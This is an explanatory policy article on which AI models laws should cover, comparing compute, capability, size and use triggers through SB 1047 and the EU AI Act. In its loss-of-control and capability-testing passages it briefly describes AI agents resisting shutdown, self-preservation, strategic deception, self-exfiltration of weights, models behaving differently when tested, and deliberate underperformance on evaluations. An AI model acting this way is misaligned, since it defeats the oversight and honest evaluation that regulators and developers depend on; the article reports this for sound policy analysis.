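# Which AI models should be regulated: loss of control, persuasion and misuse in frontier and smaller models

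## The question of which AI models a rule should cover

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can write, translate, code, answer questions and, in many cases, produce images or sound. Developers train them by running very large amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts the data well. Frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time, come from a few companies with very large budgets, while a hobbyist can run the smallest models on a laptop. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write laws for this technology, and each law has to define the models or companies it covers.

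A law that covered only the largest models would miss the harm people do with small ones, such as fraud and faked sexual images, while a law that covered every model would burden the makers of thousands of harmless ones, including student projects and programs that only transcribe speech. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two errors in safety audits, where a badly placed threshold either subjects low-risk companies to needless audits (false positives) or leaves dangerous ones unexamined (false negatives). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. It cannot remove both because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out, most risks rise gradually, while a threshold sharply divides models into those covered and those not.

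### Loss of control, persuasion and misuse

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside the control of the people responsible for them. For example, a company might use an AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, to maintain its servers, and the agent might block the engineers who try to shut it down. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it even covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. In severe cases, people have no clear way to regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes two routes to that outcome: people may gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, or AI systems may undermine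 the measures meant to restrain them.

The severe form is still partly conjectural. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a system to copy itself to new machines. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study earned a high rating for holding outside the laboratory. The systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review does not establish what later models do. For the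 most dangerous properties, a fully realistic test could itself be irresponsible to run, so the evidence could stay weak even if models had those properties.

Persuasion, as a concern for regulators, is the use of AI to change what large numbers of people believe or do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls the large-scale version harmful manipulation. For example, a chatbot could hold private conversations with a million voters and tailor its arguments to each of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings. It is still conjecture that such content would change an election or deceive the public, since study participants, unlike voters, have agreed to read the message.

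Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as cloning a woman's voice and phoning her parents to ask for money. The evidence is strongest for everyday harms. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, although systematic data on how common they are remain scarce. They also find growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is much less certain. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons, but this is weaker evidence than observing that help.

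The three concerns overlap. The telephone swindler misuses AI to persuade people, and Uuk and colleagues list persuasion as an ability that might help an AI system escape control. A rule aimed at one concern may therefore cover part of another, but the models involved may differ in size.

### Training compute

Most laws that single out frontier models do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article on the legal uses of training compute, compares it to the distance a car has travelled rather than the car's speed.

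For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state it as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for a given token, so their total parameter count would give too high a figure.

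Take a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Now take one with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. These are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26. The smaller model reaches 27 per cent of the European threshold and under 3 per cent of the American one. The larger model reaches nearly four times the European threshold but only 38 per cent of the American one. It would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP on the same quantity of text. Few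 models had passed even the European threshold by June 2025, when the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers, as cited by Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin makes no difference to the two models above, but it could matter for a model whose developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

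People who agree on how to calculate training compute can still disagree about what to include. Published estimates often count only the final run of the main training stage. The AI Act counts the cumulative total, including later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that is not public, while the Commission's guidelines leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The same model can therefore have two legitimate compute figures. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and people debating California's vetoed bill SB 1047 disagreed about how imperfect it is.

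### Where ability and size come apart

Post-training is further training of an already trained model, and it can change the model's abilities with little additional compute. For instance, a developer might train a general model on solved programming problems to make it better at programming. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that many current enhancements, including post-training and better prompting, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. If the 30-billion-parameter model above gained the equivalent of a fivefold increase, it would perform like a model trained with about 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, even though its counted training compute would have barely increased.

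In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it some of the larger model's abilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the compute that trained the larger "parent" model, but must count the compute used to generate its outputs if they are not public. If the 405-billion-parameter model wrote one trillion tokens of private training text for the 30-billion-parameter one, generating the text would add 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Even if the smaller model trained on this text in addition to the original 15 trillion tokens, its total would be only about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent would not count.

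*Beyond Training* (2026) cites an analysis in which Pistillo and Villalobos list other routes to the same end: reusing components from existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model answers. Developers use such techniques because they save money, and need not intend to avoid the law.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, suspend accounts and change the safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for other people's copies, and anyone with a copy can post-train it for a new purpose. Openness also shortens the time during which only a few companies have a dangerous ability. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025)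 put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns will shrink the advantage of very large models over small ones, though that conclusion comes from a theoretical model whose premises may not hold.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a chatbot repeats instructions that any search engine can find, the marginal risk of its doing so is close to zero, even if the instructions look alarming. The baseline changes over time, because each open-weight release becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. Ten successive releases may therefore each add little risk but together raise it well above its starting level.

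### Four scope triggers

A scope trigger is the fact that brings a model, a developer or a use under a rule. Four are commonly discussed, and they correspond roughly to the four families of threshold that Bommasani and colleagues compare. One difference among them is when a company learns that the law applies to it. If it learns this only after releasing a model, a legislator cannot impose duties on how the model is trained.

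| Scope trigger | What it measures | When it becomes known | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic spent on training | Before training, as an estimate | Operators of the data centres used |
| Tested capability | What the model can do in trials | After training, and again after each change | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Company size | Revenue or number of staff | At any time | Anyone with access to the accounts |
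| Use | How many people use the model, or what they do with it | After release | The company hosting the model; for open weights, often nobody |

A compute threshold misses models that are more capable than their size suggests, whether because of the techniques above or because they are specialised. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. A threshold also covers harmless models if their training runs were large enough. Lowering it would catch more of the dangerous small models but also many more harmless ones, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts over 200 models above 10^23 FLOP. Developers' compute figures can in principle be checked, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all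 relied on figures that developers report themselves.

A model's tested capabilities are a more direct measure of its danger. Testers either give the model a fixed set of problems (a benchmark) or try everything they can think of to draw out harmful behaviour (red-teaming). A test can show that a model has an ability, but it can hardly prove that the model lacks one. A developer that wanted to stay outside a law might also train its model to do badly on the relevant questions. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Two competent teams using different tests may also disagree about whether a law should cover the same model.

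Company size is easy to establish, and a size test spares firms that could not afford a compliance department, but size is only an indirect guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small entity can produce a highly influential model, and note that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by headcount. A size test used alone would also cover a large bank or retailer that was only trying out AI.

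A rule based on use can consider how widely a model is used. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Such a rule can also ban a particular act, such as making a sexual image of a real person without consent, whatever model the person chose. Both approaches depend on what happens after a model is released. Counting users misses a model that only a few people use to cause serious harm. A ban on an act works only if the authorities can find the offender and a later penalty can still address the harm.

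Whatever trigger a rule uses, someone has to decide whether it has been met. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York as an example.

Laws can also combine triggers, and a law that requires all of them covers fewer cases than a law that requires any one of them. California's category of "large frontier developer" requires both a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million. The 405-billion-parameter model from the worked example would not bring its developer into that category, whatever the company's revenue. In the EU, a model can enter the systemic-risk category either by passing 10^25 FLOP or by being designated by the Commission, so the 30-billion-parameter model could still come under the European duties.

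## The veto of California's SB 1047 and the dispute over compute thresholds

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on the size and cost of their training. Researchers and policy writers have argued since then about whether he was right.

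### What the bill would have covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a "covered model", one that both used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends such rules, estimates that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, based on an hourly chip price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25, well below that. Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 in July 2024, so the bill mostly concerned future models.

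The bill also covered some models that one company made by modifying another's. If a company fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted its weights by training it on more data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, the result was a new covered model and that company became its developer. Lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative", which remained the original developer's responsibility. But a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, someone who spent $50,000 training the safeguards out of a downloaded model would have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative, though a court might have read the clause differently.

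"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This clause covered loss of control. A final clause covered other harms of comparable gravity. Ordinary fraud and faked sexual images fell far below this level. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a test of marginal risk.

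SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall open weights.

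The unofficial full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also requires yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It protects employees who report a dangerous model, even one too small for the bill to cover. The state could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation that caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. If the training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

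From 2027 a state agency would have revised the compute figures every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million condition, which rose only with inflation. A cheap model would therefore have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it proved. As prices fell, larger models would also have fallen outside it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. If cloud prices had followed that trend, $100 million would have bought about 2.9 × 10^26 operations after one doubling, and the bill would not have covered any model trained with less.

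### Supporters, opponents and Newsom's reasons

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version also listed technology companies and labour organisations as supporters. It listed the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations as opponents. The campaign's page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, argued that the bill would require little or nothing new of most start-ups and that leading developers already did similar testing. These developers could still release a model's weights if they tested the model first.

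Elon Musk supported the bill, while California congresswoman Nancy Pelosi feared it would hold back innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) named OpenAI among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents. The Assembly nevertheless passed it by 49 votes to 15.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet imposed strict standards on even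 the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The message gives no example of a small model with such dangers, so the claim is a prediction. The claim also conflicts with Newsom's concern for innovation, since a bill rewritten to cover smaller models would have burdened many more companies. Newsom pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. Those bills weaken his charge that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security, because it would have been one AI law among many.

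According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto, various versions of the bill had also covered models about as capable as those above the compute threshold. Such a clause could have covered a small model that matched a large one, but the version that reached Newsom did not include it.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied to Newsom's point about use. He argued that if a developer builds a system unsafely, later restrictions on its use are unenforceable. His argument is most persuasive for open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor how people use them.

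### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds begins with scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong aims, and its failures affect more people because more people rely on it.

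The links between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are all imperfect. If each correlation were 0.8, an invented figure, then in a simple linear model with no other connection between compute and risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. Developers know how much compute they will use before training begins, so a law can require protection against theft from the first day. Cloud providers can check the amount without seeing the model's design or data. A company that cuts its compute to avoid the threshold will normally get a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately fail a particular test and lose little. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers.

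Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives companies another reason to find ways of using less compute. But the article also notes that start-ups, universities and most Chinese companies already have an obvious reason to do so. With tens of millions of dollars at stake in a large training run, a legal threshold probably adds little to that incentive.

Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold to serve only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, which it could drop if the model proved harmless. Any further safeguards the law required would depend on the test results. Under their scheme, most AI rules would not depend on compute. Rules against discrimination in hiring, for instance, would apply to hiring software of any size.

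SB 1047 followed this scheme only in part. Its ban on release depended on a risk assessment, as in the scheme. But a developer whose model passed every test would still have had to pay for a yearly audit, because a covered model could leave the category only if the thresholds changed.

*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes harm that SB 1047's compute threshold would not have prevented, even if the threshold had been lower. The Dutch tax agency used a fairly simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud, based on factors such as income and dual nationality. It wrongly flagged members of minorities and low-income families, and the paper links it to unjust debt collection, separated families and suicides. The case supports Newsom's point that use matters, but not his claim about smaller models rivaling frontier ones, because the algorithm was not a general-purpose model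 and the harm was of another kind.

Without a compute threshold, regulators would need another way to choose which models to test. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would impose costs that only the largest companies could bear, and would waste thousands of tests on models very unlikely to have those abilities. This is a good argument against replacing the threshold with universal testing, but it doesn't apply to laws that ban a harmful act, since they require no testing.

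Transformer also assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and does not settle what to do once smaller models acquire them. If open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimated in 2025, a compute threshold gives regulators some months of warning.

### Hooker's objections and the size of the efficiency gains

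*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the best-known case against thresholds. Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, a developer of language models, at the time, and Cohere turned her essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. She points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. To justify a threshold, a government would have to know at what scale a dangerous ability appears. But scaling laws reliably predict only loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, and often rest on fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with compute, while others have improved erratically.

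Hooker also shows that small models can beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose in two years from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they are based on parameters rather than compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. The leaderboard also measured general performance, which is only loosely related to danger.

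Hooker's argument is stronger for specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one such model had already exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Even Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, which need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. Newsom's argument is therefore better supported for specialised models than for smaller models in general.

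Computation at the time of use, or inference, raises a different problem because it doesn't add to a model's training compute. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make a hundred attempts from which a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly.

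Using a model this way costs more per answer, but the cost matters less for some crimes than for others. At about two operations per parameter per token, a 30-billion-parameter model that makes a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each uses:

2 × (30 × 10^9) × 10,000 × 100 = 6 × 10^16 FLOP

This is about one 45-millionth of the 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model in the earlier example. Someone planning a single attack could easily afford it, but a scammer who used that much compute on each of ten million messages would pay far more.

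Post-training also adds little to the compute count. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the main training stage. Heim and Koessler report that the share is usually about 1 per cent and that the highest they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. They would leave this compute out of the legal count, partly because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

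Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, cite research from 2023 that found gains of between fivefold and twentyfold, close to the earlier estimate. They attribute these gains to post-training, while Hooker attributes them to computation at the time of use. The two figures overlap, so multiplying them would count the same improvement twice.

Heim and Koessler reply that developers can enhance large models too, and that some techniques work better on them. A small model may improve greatly and still remain far behind the frontier. Whether this answers Hooker depends on the harm regulators fear. If they fear abilities that no model has yet shown, they have reason to watch the most advanced models. But some abilities, such as finding flaws in ordinary software, become dangerous at a fixed level, and a small model that reaches that level is dangerous however far ahead the frontier has moved.

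Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability from year to year. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measured this progress, and no agreement on which test of performance to use, so any single yearly figure deserves caution. The rate matters a great deal to a legislator. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after:

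years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*)

If the compute requirement halves every year, it falls to a tenth of its original level in 3.3 years. If it falls by two-thirds every year, this takes 2.1 years, and if it falls by 90% every year, it takes one year. These rates are illustrative, not estimates, but they show how quickly a fixed threshold could go out of date.

### Revising the threshold or starting from capability

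As training methods improve, smaller models become more dangerous, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. More small companies and universities will also be able to train models that exceed it, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more harmless models every year while missing a growing number of dangerous small ones.

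Heim and Koessler add that a model of a given ability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself, so a regulator need not lower the threshold as fast as training methods improve. They would let regulators revise the threshold, as the AI Act allows the European Commission to do.

Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, including tests for the risks that worried the government. The European Union defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60 per cent of the median. Regulators would always have a manageable number of models to examine, including some already in use.

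But a model's rank does not show whether it is dangerous. The top 5 per cent might all be harmless one year, and in another year half of all models might be able to help with a serious cyberattack. Ranking models would also require testing every one of them, which would bring back the burden on start-ups unless the tests were very cheap.

In September 2024, Newsom asked three California academics and policy experts for advice. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommended that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value. SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, kept a compute threshold and added a test of company revenue.

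Researchers were still debating in 2026 whether capability standards should replace compute as the starting point for regulation. *Beyond Training* cites Watson, who wants a weighted measure of several sources of capability, and Erben and colleagues, who defend training compute and propose ways to measure and update it. Its author, Samar Ansari, would keep compute as a preliminary screen and add rules for models in use.

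A capability standard would have been hard to write in 2024. Heim and Koessler date the first paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities to about a year before their own, and found researchers using several competing tests even for mathematics. SB 1047 left developers to devise their own tests and keep the records, which might have helped regulators write a common standard later. Hooker worried that regulators might never do so, because the first numbers in a new field are hard to replace. She thinks the compute threshold in the American executive order probably shaped the European debate, although neither government had published a scientific case for its choice.

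## The European Union's category of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the same month that Californian legislators passed SB 1047. The Act also uses training compute to single out large models, but unlike SB 1047, it lets developers dispute the result and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add models below the threshold.

The Act also has rules based on use. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* contrasts models with systemic risk, which may be dangerous before anyone knows how people will use them, with "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies by their purpose, such as credit scoring. The high-risk rules apply whatever the model's size, so they address much of Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored use. The duties for the largest models already apply, but companies do not have to follow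 the high-risk rules yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

### How a model enters the category

Article 51 of the Act covers only general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The same reasoning would exclude specialised biological tools, such as a model that only designs proteins, however dangerous they were. The case against compute thresholds is strongest for these tools.

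A general-purpose model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also specify benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

The definition is relative, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as the leading models improve. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the threshold. By April 2025 two models had passed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. As training runs grow, more models will pass the threshold without being among the most advanced.

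Article 52 of the AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate total training compute before a large run begins. A company planning a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission before training is complete and explain how it reached the figure.

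The provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It carries the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It cannot base the argument on its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as a way of managing the risk that doesn't remove a model from the category. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

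The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case each year for rebutting the presumption. This helps harmless models leave the category, but dangerous ones could leave too. Suppose a leading model in 2026 can find serious flaws in widely used software. A model with the same ability in 2028 might trail the leaders by enough for its developer to rebut the presumption, but it would be just as useful to a criminal if the software was no better protected.

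The Act's definition of systemic risk also ties the category to frontier models. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. If small models can write fraudulent messages as well as large ones, the resulting fraud is hard to fit within this definition, even if people lose a lot of money.

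Designation is the main way to bring in a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
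- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach, including the numbers of business and individual users.

The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A mid-sized model could therefore qualify because many companies depend on it. A model with few users but one dangerous skill, such as hacking, would be harder to designate, unless the Commission decided that this skill alone matched the capabilities of the leading models. After designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and give new reasons for the request.

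Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty about these models. The criticism applies more to designation than to the compute threshold, because a developer can calculate its training compute but not whether officials will consider its model's impact equivalent to that of a frontier model.

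### Cumulative compute and the one-third rule

The guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps only the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models or starts from existing weights, it must add the compute that trained those weights. It may leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score the main model's answers during training.

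Under these rules, a developer that starts from the weights of Llama 3.1 405B must count the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it, which alone exceeds the threshold. If the developer instead distils the model into a smaller one, it need not count that compute, as in the earlier example, and the smaller model may stay well below the threshold even if it acquires much of the larger one's ability.

Training compute used after release also counts toward the threshold, because the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10^24 on updates, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The company must then notify the Commission, even if it calls each update a new model.

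When another company modifies the model, the guidelines apply a one-third rule. The company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk category, the modified model then enters it too. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

At six operations per parameter per token, this corresponds to training the whole model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, a third of the original number. If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

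A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that small modifications should not bring unduly heavy obligations. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit of a third of the original model's training compute. Most fine-tuning uses around 1 per cent, so a modification can greatly change what a model will do and still fall far below the limit.

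Someone who trains the safeguards out of a downloaded model using little compute therefore does not become its provider under these guidelines. SB 1047 had a similar gap. In the EU, the original developer keeps some responsibility if its model is in the category. The Commission chose the one-third threshold because it thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the risk, which implies that the provider should consider smaller ones. Mondaq also lists the possibility of removing safeguards as a factor in systemic risk. A developer whose open-weight model is outside the category has no equivalent duty to assess what others might do with it.

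### The added duties and the code's four risks

The Act gives open-source models some exemptions, but only outside the systemic-risk category. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let people use, modify and share the model without payment. A licence that requires a separate agreement once a product reaches a certain number of users does not qualify.

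| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model outside the category | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators and companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
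| Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Record and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

In the Commission's view, serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Providers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so the later deadline applies to that model. This leaves little protection against misuse in the meantime, since people can already download the weights.

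A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and names four risks that providers must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as helping someone to make a weapon;
- loss of control;
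- cyber offence, such as enabling large-scale attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation.

The four risks are narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk, which also mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. The list omits fraud and faked sexual images. Other rules, including a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, address some of these harms. The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques regardless of the model's size.

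Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies in this position may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

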